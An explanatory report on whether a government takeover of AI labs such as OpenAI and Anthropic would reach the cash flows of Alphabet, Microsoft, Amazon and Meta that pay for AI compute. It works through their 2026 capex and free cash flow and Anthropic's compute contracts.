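# Would nationalizing AI labs reach the big-tech cash flows that pay for computing power?

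## Labs, hyperscalers and what a takeover would mean

Nationalizing an AI lab would give a government a company that trains AI models, but would not by itself give it the chips and data centers that the company uses. Most of the chips and data centers behind the leading models belong to a few very large technology companies, chiefly Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon and Meta. These companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on them, and much of that money comes from older businesses such as advertising, software and online retail. A government that seized only OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, would own two of the biggest users of computing power but very little of the money that pays for it. Whether the government would have to take over the big technology companies too depends on whether they would keep spending if it left them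 alone.

### What a lab does and where its compute comes from

A frontier lab trains the most capable AI models. In training, the lab runs vast amounts of text, code and other data through a network of artificial neurons and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve. A single large training run can occupy tens of thousands of specialized chips for months. Researchers first run many smaller experiments to find out what is worth trying at full size. After training, the lab needs chips to answer customers' requests, which the industry calls inference. "Compute" means the chips, the data centers that house them and the processing they supply.

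AI labs buy most of their compute to develop new models, and they spend more as their plans become more ambitious. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving users of Claude. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

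A hyperscaler is a company that builds and runs data centers on the largest scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, estimated that five of them (the four companies above, plus Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It found that Google owned the most because of its own chips, called TPUs. It also estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the best-resourced labs together, including those inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half.

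A lab that lacks data centers rents them, usually for years at a time. The supplier finds land and power, buys the chips and pays for construction. Dina (2026) reports in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that TensorWave, a much smaller firm than the hyperscalers, will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity (measured by the electrical power a data center draws) on AMD chips over six years. OpenAI has also leased an entire 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*.

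A supplier that builds for one customer wants some assurance of payment, so it asks for a minimum commitment, a sum the customer owes whether or not it uses the capacity, provided the supplier delivers it. The AIStockWire newsletter's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) reports, based on Anthropic's filings, that Anthropic has agreed to such terms with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic can end any of those three contracts if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

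### Three arrangements of lab and parent

OpenAI and Anthropic are stand-alone labs with their own shares, staff and accounts. They rent most of their compute, and Epoch AI described them as depending almost entirely on the hyperscalers for it. They are not fully independent of their suppliers, though. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are all among Anthropic's backers. In its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that its main cloud suppliers are also competitors, who could put their own need for compute first. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) noted that these suppliers also buy Anthropic's models. Anthropic hopes to reduce its dependence on them through a program called Anthropic Direct, though it will still rent the compute. Outside partners secure the sites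 and power and manage the data centers, and Anthropic leases the compute for five years at a total rent of $125.2 billion.

A government that seized a stand-alone lab would get its researchers, model weights and products. It would also take on the bills for the lab's rented machines, and could keep using them if the contracts survived the change of owner. The data centers and most of the chips would remain in private hands.

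Google DeepMind and Meta's AI unit are parts of cash-rich parents rather than separate companies that rent their compute. Epoch AI noted that these labs presumably run mostly on compute the parent owns, although Meta has also signed deals to rent some. Alphabet shares its compute among DeepMind, other uses within Google and outside customers of its cloud business, according to Epoch AI. A law that nationalized "Google DeepMind" would therefore have to set a takeover boundary between the businesses the state takes and those it leaves. If the state took only the researchers and the model weights, it would have no compute to run the lab until Alphabet agreed to rent it some. Taking the chips too would mean seizing machines that other businesses depend on, possibly including some that Anthropic rents.

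xAI, Elon Musk's lab and the maker of the chatbot Grok, is the awkward case. It merged with the social network X, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, then acquired the combined business, as Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) recounted. On the surface this looks like DeepMind's position: an expensive lab beside a profitable older business, in this case Starlink, which sells internet access by satellite. The investor Tunguz wrote of the company's 2025 figures that "Starlink funds the enterprise". His own numbers support that only in part. SpaceX as a whole had adjusted earnings of $6.6 billion in 2025, before interest, tax and depreciation, and it put $12.7 billion into long-lived assets for AI.

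The gap has since widened. In the third quarter of 2026, the segment that holds Starlink made an operating profit of $2.37 billion, while the AI segment, now renamed Super Intelligence, invested $16.44 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). The satellite profits would have covered about a seventh of that investment. Yet SpaceX's cash rose from $15.85 billion at the end of March, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*, to $51.3 billion at the end of September, according to SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026). The company listed on the stock market between those dates. Lenders and new shareholders must be paying for a good part of the chips.

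SpaceX also leases computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. One contract with Anthropic is worth $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to the newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Those leases are in the same business segment as Grok and X's advertising, so a government that seized the whole segment to get xAI would also collect rent from Anthropic. If it took only the people who train Grok, Musk would keep the data centers. The parent company may also change, because SpaceX has disclosed that it is evaluating a combination with Tesla, Musk's car company.

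### Capex and cash flow

Whether a parent can keep building depends on its cash. Suppose a company sells advertising and rents out data centers. In one year it receives $100 billion from customers, of which $90 billion is for advertising and $10 billion is rent from a single AI lab. It spends $60 billion on wages, electricity, taxes and other running costs, which leaves $40 billion in operating cash flow. It then spends $30 billion on new data centers and chips. Spending on long-lived assets like these is called capital expenditure, or capex. The $10 billion that remains after capex is its free cash flow.

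Suppose the company raises capex to $55 billion the next year and nothing else changes. Free cash flow is now minus $15 billion, and the company has to cover the difference with savings, borrowing or new shares. The business can still be profitable, but it is building faster than its customers' payments allow, which it can do for as long as it has savings or investors will fund it.

When a stand-alone lab rents computing power, the rent is usually a running cost, so it lowers the lab's operating cash flow. The capex on the rented machines appears in the accounts of the company that owns them, so the lab's own accounts leave out most of the money spent on construction.

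### What counts as nationalization

Nationalization means the state takes ownership of a company or its assets, either wholly or through a controlling share. A labs-only takeover would nationalize the stand-alone labs and leave the hyperscalers in private hands.

The word "controlling" in that definition is hard to apply to AI companies because they have separated voting power from financial stakes. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its prospectus, sets out a plan under which a single share, held by a company the co-founders organized, carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. A trust of people without a financial stake in the company elects the majority of the board. The shares held by Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly carry no votes. A government could therefore buy nearly all of Anthropic's ordinary stock on the market and still not control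 the company. Musk held 85.1% of the voting power at SpaceX when it filed to list.

A minority stake is much weaker than nationalization. The US government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel, and The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites that precedent when discussing President Trump's interest in shares of the leading labs. Such a stake entitles the state to a portion of any dividends and perhaps some votes, but management still decides how many data centers to build.

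Regulation limits what owners may do without changing who owns the company. The Cairo Review's essay describes outright seizure as the most extreme of many possible controls. It predicts that Washington will tighten control in steps, starting with reporting and testing, then requiring government permission for some training runs and releases, and then giving the government priority in the use of hardware and power. It calls the early steps "soft nationalization" and says they are under way. The term is useful for describing who decides when a model is safe to release, but it is misleading about who controls the money, since a regulated Alphabet still owns its advertising income and chooses what to do with it.

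Compelled supply lies somewhere between the two. The main American instrument is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'. The government used it to redirect medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, recounts how the Department of War threatened in February 2026 to use it against Anthropic in a dispute over the terms on which the military could use Claude. Applied to a hyperscaler, such an order could give the government's computing jobs priority on existing machines. Making the company build next year's machines with its own money would be a far larger demand.

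### Two senses of "reach"

A government that took over the labs to keep advancing frontier AI under its own direction would need more data centers, because larger training runs need more chips than exist today. Anthropic told investors that its work depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", and a change of owner would not alter that. If private companies stopped building, the state would have to pay for the data centers itself or do without the larger runs. A government that wanted only to inspect AI models, or to stop anyone from training bigger ones, would have little reason to care about the hyperscalers' building plans and might welcome cuts to them.

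A takeover could "reach" the big-tech cash flows in two senses. The first is that the state could direct how the money is used. In the invented example, a government that seized the lab would control the lab's revenue and any cash it had in the bank, but not the $90 billion from advertisers. In this sense, a takeover of the labs alone falls short almost by definition, and the remaining question is how much money is inside the labs and how much is outside them.

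The other is the effect on the owners' reasons to spend, which a takeover can weaken even if the state takes none of their money. Suppose the government stops paying the lab's $10 billion rent. If the company's costs stay the same, its operating cash flow drops to $30 billion, which still exactly covers its original capex. But it has lost the tenant it was building for, and it may wonder whether the government will take the data centers next.

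jhallard's essay gives the pessimistic version of this argument. Once seizure becomes a real possibility, investors lower their valuations of every lab, the labs struggle to raise money, and their commitments to buy compute start to look doubtful, all before the government has taken any chips. The essay presents this as a thought experiment, and it should be weighed as one. In the same scenario, however, the government ends up guaranteeing the lab's compute contracts, and a hyperscaler might well prefer a customer backed by the treasury to a start-up that depends on its next round of fundraising.

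How much the hyperscalers' reasons for building computing capacity depend on the labs is open to dispute. If the leading labs used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and some of that was inside Google and Meta, then the hyperscalers had plenty of other uses for what they built. But in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, a conversation with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, Patel (2026) forecasts that the two stand-alone labs will control most of the usable supply within a few years, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. If the forecast is right, a takeover of only those two companies would affect the hyperscalers' plans more each year, even though the state would still not control the advertising money.

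## Company accounts: where the money for compute comes from

Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. In 2025, the four companies paid for their chips largely from the surplus earned by search, advertising, business software and cloud services. By the autumn of 2026, this was true only of Microsoft. The other three were spending more on long-lived assets than all their businesses brought in, and lenders and shareholders were helping to make up the difference.

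A government that nationalized only the labs would therefore leave the income of the older businesses, and the ability to borrow against it, in private hands.

### The four companies side by side

The figures in the table are in billions of dollars and come from the companies' earnings releases, some of them through press reports. They cover July to September 2026, the first quarter of Microsoft's 2027 fiscal year, except for Amazon's operating and free cash flow. Those cover the past twelve months, the period Amazon highlights in its release.

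| | Alphabet | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 42.3 | 58.0 | 168.3 (twelve months) | 32.8 |
| Capex | 51.4 | 45.2 (with finance leases) | 75.9 | 34.9 (with lease principal) |
| Free cash flow | −9.1 | Positive | −42.4 (twelve months) | −2.1 |
| Total operating income | 40.6 | 45.9 | 28.1 | 13.0 |
| Operating income by segment | Google Services 39.2; Google Cloud 11.1; everything else −9.7 | Agents and Infra 40.6; Devices and Consumer 5.3 | AWS 17.8; North America 8.7; International 1.6 | Family of Apps 17.1; Reality Labs −4.1 |
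| Capex expected in all of 2026 | 195–205 | About 170 | About 220 | 135–145 |

Google Services is mostly search, YouTube and other advertising. Agents and Infra combines Microsoft's Azure cloud with its office and server software. AWS (Amazon Web Services) is Amazon's cloud business, and Amazon's other two segments are mainly retail. Family of Apps is Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, while Reality Labs works on virtual and augmented reality. The figures for "Everything else" at Alphabet and Devices and Consumer at Microsoft are each the company's total minus its other segments.

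Capex figures are hard to compare because companies count leases differently. A company can buy a data center outright or take a finance lease, a long rental that accountants treat much like a purchase on credit. Alphabet's figure is the cash it paid for property and equipment in the quarter. Microsoft adds the assets it obtained under finance leases, which it will mostly pay for in later years. Meta adds only the part of its lease payments that reduced what it owed. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports $75.9 billion for Amazon, which apparently excludes finance leases, since Fitzgerald counts them and arrives at $78.7 billion. Fitzgerald's $210 billion total combines these different measures. It is good enough to show the trend, but small differences between the companies mean little.

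Microsoft's free cash flow is not the $12.8 billion left after subtracting its capex from its operating cash flow, because capex includes debts the company took on as well as cash it paid out. According to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), Microsoft said its cash payments for property and equipment had grown faster than its total capex because it pays for some goods after they arrive and because finance leases made up a smaller part of the total.

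Operating income, which is what a business earns after running costs but before interest and tax, is not cash either. When a company buys a server that it expects to use for six years, it pays the full price at once but records only a sixth of it as a cost each year, which is called depreciation. A company that is building quickly can therefore report record profits while running short of cash.

Net income is an even worse guide because it includes changes in the value of shares the companies hold in other firms, including the labs. Amazon (2026) reported that its operating income rose from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion while its net income fell slightly, mainly because it did not repeat the previous year's $9.5 billion gain on its investments in Anthropic. Microsoft's net income rose 32% with the effects of its OpenAI investment and 18% without them, according to its *FY27 Q1*. A lab's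 higher valuation makes its backers' shares worth more, but gives them no money for chips until they sell the shares or borrow against them.

### Alphabet's quarter, line by line

Alphabet has the clearest accounts of the four for this purpose, and Rijo (2026) details them in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. The company's net income was $26.5 billion. To calculate operating cash flow, accountants add back costs that used no cash in the quarter: depreciation ($8.4 billion), pay in shares ($8.6 billion), losses on securities ($9.0 billion) and other adjustments (about $7.2 billion). That makes $59.7 billion. They then subtract $17.4 billion tied up in inventory, unpaid customer bills, taxes and similar items, which leaves operating cash flow of $42.3 billion.

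Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, or 121% of its operating cash flow, which left free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion. A year earlier, its operations had generated $48.4 billion, and it had spent $24.0 billion of that on property and equipment.

Some of the shortfall came from unusual payments, including a $5.2 billion European fine over Alphabet's Android phone software (Rijo 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Without that payment, free cash flow would have been about minus $3.9 billion. Inventory is likely to be a more lasting drain. Google now sells its TPU chips to other companies as complete systems, and Alphabet put $11.0 billion of cash into inventory in the first nine months of 2026. Spending on chips held for sale reduces operating cash flow and is not counted as capex.

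Alphabet's capex has risen in each of the past four quarters, from $24.0 billion to $27.9 billion, $35.7 billion, $44.9 billion and then $51.4 billion. Over the first nine months of 2026, it spent $132.0 billion on capex while its operations brought in $127.1 billion in cash, a shortfall of $4.8 billion. It expects capex to rise again in the fourth quarter.

Google Services, which includes search and advertising, had operating income of $39.2 billion before tax, about three-quarters of Alphabet's capex for the quarter. Google Cloud earned another $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Together, the two earned about $1 billion less than Alphabet spent on capex.

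Google Cloud's operating income grew by $7.5 billion from $3.6 billion a year earlier, while the operating income of the whole company grew by about $9.4 billion. Alphabet no longer needs advertising profits to cover losses in its cloud business, although some of the cloud income comes from AI labs renting computing power.

Everything outside the two segments lost $9.7 billion. In past years this category has included the cost of developing Alphabet's general AI models, along with head-office costs and some legal charges, so Google DeepMind's work presumably accounts for a good part of the loss. If so, a government that seized DeepMind alone would take over a large expense and leave both profitable segments with Alphabet.

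To cover the gap, Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes, which are loans from investors, and $12.4 billion of new shares. It bought back no shares, though it had been doing so a year earlier. The $41.1 billion it raised is more than four times the quarter's shortfall, probably because it was also raising money for the fourth quarter. To reach its plan for the year, Alphabet must spend another $63–73 billion by the end of December. If its operations again bring in $42.3 billion, it will be $21–31 billion short. It had $32 billion of the new money left after covering the third-quarter gap, before paying dividends and repaying older debt.

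The building boom has so far reduced Alphabet's profits only a little. Depreciation of $8.4 billion is about a sixth of what the company spent on new assets in the same three months. In remarks Fitzgerald quotes, Alphabet said about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally lasts six years, and the rest on data centers, which last between seven and 40 years. The servers it bought in the third quarter alone will add more than $5 billion a year to its costs.

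Rijo reports that Alphabet's quarterly filing also lists $924.4 billion in purchase commitments for chips, servers, electricity, video rights and other things, which is roughly five years of operating cash flow at the rate of the past twelve months. Another $130.5 billion is for data center and energy leases that have not yet started. A buyer of the whole company would take on these commitments, but a government that seized only the stand-alone labs would leave them with Alphabet, along with the search income needed to pay for them.

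### Microsoft still pays its own way

Microsoft's operations brought in $58.0 billion in the quarter, and its Agents and Infra segment earned $40.6 billion, according to *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报* (杨, 2026). Its free cash flow was still positive, 财联社 reports, and it returned $10.2 billion to shareholders in dividends and share buybacks. Microsoft could redirect some of that money into data centers before it needed to borrow for them, whereas Alphabet has already stopped buying back shares.

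Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expected capital expenditure of about $170 billion in calendar year 2026, down from the $175 billion the company had previously planned. Hood attributed the lower third-quarter spending partly to late deliveries of capacity from other firms and said demand still exceeded supply.

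Microsoft has also shifted its spending towards short-lived assets such as processors. 财联社 reports that these now make up about 75% of its capex, up from 50% a year earlier. About $34 billion of the quarter's $45.2 billion in capex therefore went on equipment that Microsoft will have to replace within a few years. This spending is easier to cut than spending on a half-finished building, so Microsoft could change its plans fairly quickly if it lost a large customer or began to fear seizure. A state that took the machines would also soon need money to replace them.

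### Amazon and the limits of retail

Amazon spends the most on computing power, and the evidence that an older business funds that spending is weakest. AWS earned $17.8 billion of the company's $28.1 billion in operating income, and the other businesses earned $10.3 billion. Fitzgerald puts AWS's capital spending at $51.1 billion, nearly three times its profit. Over the past twelve months, Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion, 29% more than the year before, but free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion because purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion.

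Amazon's advertising business had sales of $19.6 billion in the quarter, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). It is probably very profitable, because Amazon sells the space on a website it already runs. But Amazon includes advertising in its retail segments and doesn't report its profit separately, so outsiders cannot tell whether it supports AWS or mostly keeps retail profitable.

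Not all of Amazon's capex goes to compute. The company spent $128 billion in 2025 and plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, including on robots, semiconductors and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). By Fitzgerald's figures, about a third of the third-quarter total fell outside AWS. Counting all four companies' capex as AI spending therefore overstates that spending, mainly because of Amazon.

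### Meta has advertising but little to rent out

Meta is the clearest example of a company paying for compute with advertising revenue. Advertising supplied $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion in revenue, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Meta has no cloud business comparable to AWS, Azure or Google Cloud, so it has to recover what it spends on data centers through better advertising or new products. One such product is Muse, its family of AI models. Meta says Muse is very expensive to run for now, but expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

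*Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that Meta's Family of Apps segment earned $17.1 billion and that the company's operating cash flow was $32.8 billion. The profit looks lower than usual because Meta took a $9.9 billion charge to settle lawsuits over social media and teenagers' mental health. If the whole charge fell on Family of Apps, the segment would have earned $27.0 billion without it, or 77% of Meta's capex. Google Services earned enough to cover 76% of Alphabet's capex. By this rough measure, each advertising business pays for about three-quarters of its parent's capital spending.

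Meta's free cash flow of minus $2.1 billion is a small shortfall, but it will probably grow. Meta had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September and expects to spend $135–145 billion in the full year, which leaves $49–59 billion for the last three months. It forecasts that revenue will rise to $73–76 billion, but even if all the extra revenue turned into cash, Meta would be roughly $5–18 billion short for the quarter.

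Partners also fund some of Meta's data centers. Fitzgerald notes that Meta owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. It has committed to invest its 20% and then lease the sites, starting in 2028 and 2029. Partners must therefore provide about $33 billion for buildings mainly for Meta's use, and none of that appears in Meta's capex. Meta also plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, which it could use to pay for investment without diluting anyone's control.

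Meta would lose almost no customers in a labs-only takeover because it rents out so little computing power. It could still spend its advertising revenue on chips. It is less clear whether it would still want to spend as much, because Muse is partly meant to compete with the labs that the state would then own.

### How long the shortfall might last

Fitzgerald finds that the four companies' combined free cash flow over the past twelve months was $62.4 billion, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. Alphabet's was $19.7 billion and Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion, so Microsoft and Meta together generated about $85 billion. Most of that must have come from Microsoft, since Meta generated only about $11 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening financial divide, with some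 of Microsoft's rivals turning more to the capital markets.

Microsoft CFO Amy Hood expects the company's free cash flow to stay positive through its fiscal year 2027. Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly" in 2027, and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more".

A simple projection suggests that neither Alphabet nor Amazon will soon close the gap between its operating cash flow and its capex. Alphabet's operating cash flow grew 13% in the first nine months of 2026. If it keeps growing at that rate, its twelve-month total will reach about $203 billion a year from now, roughly what the company plans to spend in 2026. Amazon's has been growing at 29%, which would take it to $217 billion, against planned 2026 capex of about $220 billion. Each company would therefore need a year of growth just to pay for this year's capex, and both intend to build more next year. The projection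 is crude, and cloud income could grow faster. Amazon expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. But free cash flow recovers only when operating cash flow grows faster than capex, which had not happened at either company by September.

Fitzgerald thinks the companies' combined capex will likely reach a trillion dollars in 2027 unless the industry slows itself down. Their own guidance for 2026 totals $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion at the start of the year, and they raised it even as their free cash flow disappeared.

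### Why the old profits still matter

Search and advertising remain important to funding computing power. Companies now borrow to buy additional chips, but lenders are mostly relying on those older businesses to repay the loans.

An ordinary corporate note is a claim on the whole company. Someone who lends to Alphabet only has to believe that Alphabet will be able to pay, even if a particular data center never makes money. At an illustrative interest rate of 5%, Alphabet's $28.7 billion of new notes would cost it about $1.4 billion a year in interest, which Google Services earns in less than four days. Rating agencies look at the same income when they grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and a high grade means cheaper loans. A stand-alone lab that wanted to borrow as much would have to persuade lenders that its own revenue will last.

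Income from older businesses also covers the risk that chips wear out before the debt is repaid. If a company finances six-year servers with a ten-year loan, it has to make the last four years of payments with income from newer machines or another business. Alphabet can use its income from search. A government that took Alphabet's data centers but not search would not get the income that made them cheap to finance, and would have to replace it with its own credit.

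Alphabet also uses its financial strength to support data centers it does not own. Rijo reports that it has given $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment. Alphabet has promised to pay if the tenants stop paying. The search business therefore backs some compute that appears in neither Alphabet's capex nor its assets.

Companies that rely on investors to fund construction are also exposed to short-term falls in the stock market, which a company building entirely from its own cash can ignore. Amazon's shares fell 7% in late trading after its results, and Alphabet's dropped sharply the day after its own, as D'Innocenzio reports. Meta's shares also fell when it disclosed negative free cash flow, according to Herrera. If a seizure of the labs frightened lenders and shareholders, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta would now face higher financing costs,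 even if the state had taken nothing from them. Microsoft would be less affected. In 2025, when all four could pay from their own cash, a labs-only takeover would have affected their building plans much less in this way.

### Who owns the chips

The companies with the money also own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that five companies held 71% of it at the end of 2025. One of the five is Oracle, a software company with a growing cloud business, which is not in the table, so the four companies in the table held less than 71%.

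Some of that belongs to large companies with their own AI ambitions. SpaceX's AI investment in the third quarter of 2026, for example, was almost half as large as Meta's entire capex. Another part belongs to specialist cloud firms such as TensorWave, which do little except buy AI chips and rent them out. The estimate covers the whole world, so some of the remainder is beyond the reach of any American law.

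The figures for the end of 2025 are already becoming outdated. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' capex over their history at just over $2 trillion, and they spent about $515 billion of it, roughly a quarter, in the first nine months of 2026. Their share of the world's compute may have risen again since Epoch AI made its estimate, though Oracle, SpaceX and the specialists have been building too.

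Ownership is also a less reliable guide to control than it seems. Microsoft rents capacity from outside suppliers, so their late deliveries could delay its plans. Google no longer owns the TPU systems it sells. Meta will lease from sites in which it holds only a one-fifth stake, and Alphabet's rent guarantees allow some firms outside the four to build data centers that they own. A government that took over only the chips the four companies own would miss machines they use and finance.

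### Which dollar bought which chip

Because money is interchangeable, company accounts cannot show which source of cash paid for a given purchase. In the third quarter, Alphabet received $42.3 billion from its operations and $41.1 billion from selling notes and shares, and it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment. Either source could have covered about four-fifths of that spending, with the other covering the rest and adding to the company's savings for the next quarter.

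The effect of a takeover depends on how Alphabet would respond to losing one source of money. If it lost its search revenue, it could hardly borrow on the same terms and would have to cut back a great deal. Losing the rent that AI labs pay for computing power would leave it with most of its income but fewer reasons to build more. Both predictions are guesses about what managers would decide, since quarterly reports show only what they decided with all the money available.

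The companies' reporting segments are too broad to help much in estimating how much cloud income would be at risk if the state took the labs. Microsoft went from three segments to two this quarter and now reports a single profit figure for Azure, where AI companies rent their machines, and Microsoft 365, an old and very profitable software business. Microsoft discloses Azure's revenue, $33.2 billion in the quarter, but outsiders can no longer separate the profit of the computing business from that of the software that helps to pay for it. Google Cloud likewise combines rent from Anthropic with sales of TPU systems and ordinary services to thousands of other firms. Finding out how much income is at risk therefore requires looking at the labs' contracts.

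## Contracts and prospectuses: how much spending rests on the labs

OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue between July and September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). In the whole of Microsoft's previous fiscal year, it brought in $24.1 billion. The $10 billion equals 30% of Azure's revenue for the quarter, though it includes a share of OpenAI's own sales as well as payments for computing. A government that seized OpenAI would have no claim on Microsoft's software profits, but it would become one of Microsoft's largest customers, and Microsoft would have to decide how much computing capacity to build for it.

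Company accounts mostly don't show this dependence. American accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that supplies at least 10% of its revenue in a year (Cape Fear Advisors, *Adding It Up*, October 2026), but the hyperscalers are so large that enormous contracts can fall below that threshold. Cape Fear Advisors' November *Adding It Up* (2026) puts the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments at 4.1% of Alphabet's revenue, 2.1% of Microsoft's and 1.5% of Amazon's. Amazon names Anthropic in its filings anyway, but Microsoft does not, and Alphabet refers only to "a private company". The best evidence is therefore in Anthropic's prospectus.

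### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026 and amended it on November 2 and November 10. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, based on the first version. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the first amendment gave a total of $895.4 billion for purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The second amendment raised that total to $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

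Anthropic's payments are largest in the next few years. It owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Almost all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. The payments average about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030, then only about $30 billion a year. If Anthropic keeps growing, it will sign more contracts for the 2030s, but its suppliers cannot count on them yet.

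Three of the contracts are with hyperscalers and set minimum commitments. The table's figures, in billions of dollars, come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. The table also includes SpaceX, whose contracts work differently.

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Average per year | How Anthropic can leave |
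|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | 16.5 | Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | 11.0 | The same, for a breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | November 2026 to mid-2033 | 6.7 | The same, for a breach by Microsoft; also any block of capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
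| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | Into 2029 | About 37 once SpaceX has delivered everything | 90 days' notice, after first periods ending in January and March 2027 |

The Google and Amazon contracts contain a true-up, which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. Google's minimum was $114.5 billion in the October filing and rose to $121.3 billion a week later. If Anthropic bought $100 billion of computing from Google over the whole period, it would owe about $21 billion more.

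Anthropic has also agreed to buy more computing on Google's TPU chips from several providers, including Google, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It expects this to cost $125–150 billion, but leaves it out of its table of commitments because the amount depends on delivery, price and other conditions. The $900.9 billion figure is therefore too low as a forecast of Anthropic's spending. It also overstates what Anthropic must spend, since it appears to include contracts that either side can end early.

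The three minimums add up to $276.2 billion, or about 31% of the total. The rest goes to a long list of other suppliers, many of them much more exposed to Anthropic than the hyperscalers are. By Cape Fear Advisors' measure, Anthropic's commitments run at 39% of yearly revenue for both the chip designer Broadcom and the server network operator Akamai, 63% for SpaceX, and about 23 times for Nscale, a young data center company. These firms would be in trouble long before Alphabet if Anthropic stopped paying.

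### Whether Anthropic can pay

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion, up 47% from the second quarter, and spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure, up 77%. That spending equaled 58% of its revenue. In the first half of 2025, Zinner reports, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute.

Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its third-quarter compute bill, on capacity it had reserved only for a short time. It told investors that this capacity costs much more than comparable capacity under its long contracts. The short-term compute and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a program that matches employees' donations turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million, Rijo reports.

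The expensive rentals result partly from caution. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company had to order compute years before it knew how much revenue it would bring in, and that it planned for growth near the 10th percentile of its expectations. When demand exceeded that plan, Anthropic had to buy more compute at short notice. Suppliers with spare machines were earning money from Anthropic that no minimum commitment guaranteed, and a new owner could cut that spending first.

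Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It then raised a record $81.3 billion in its November listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together, these sums would cover its commitments for the next 12 months three times over, even if it had no revenue.

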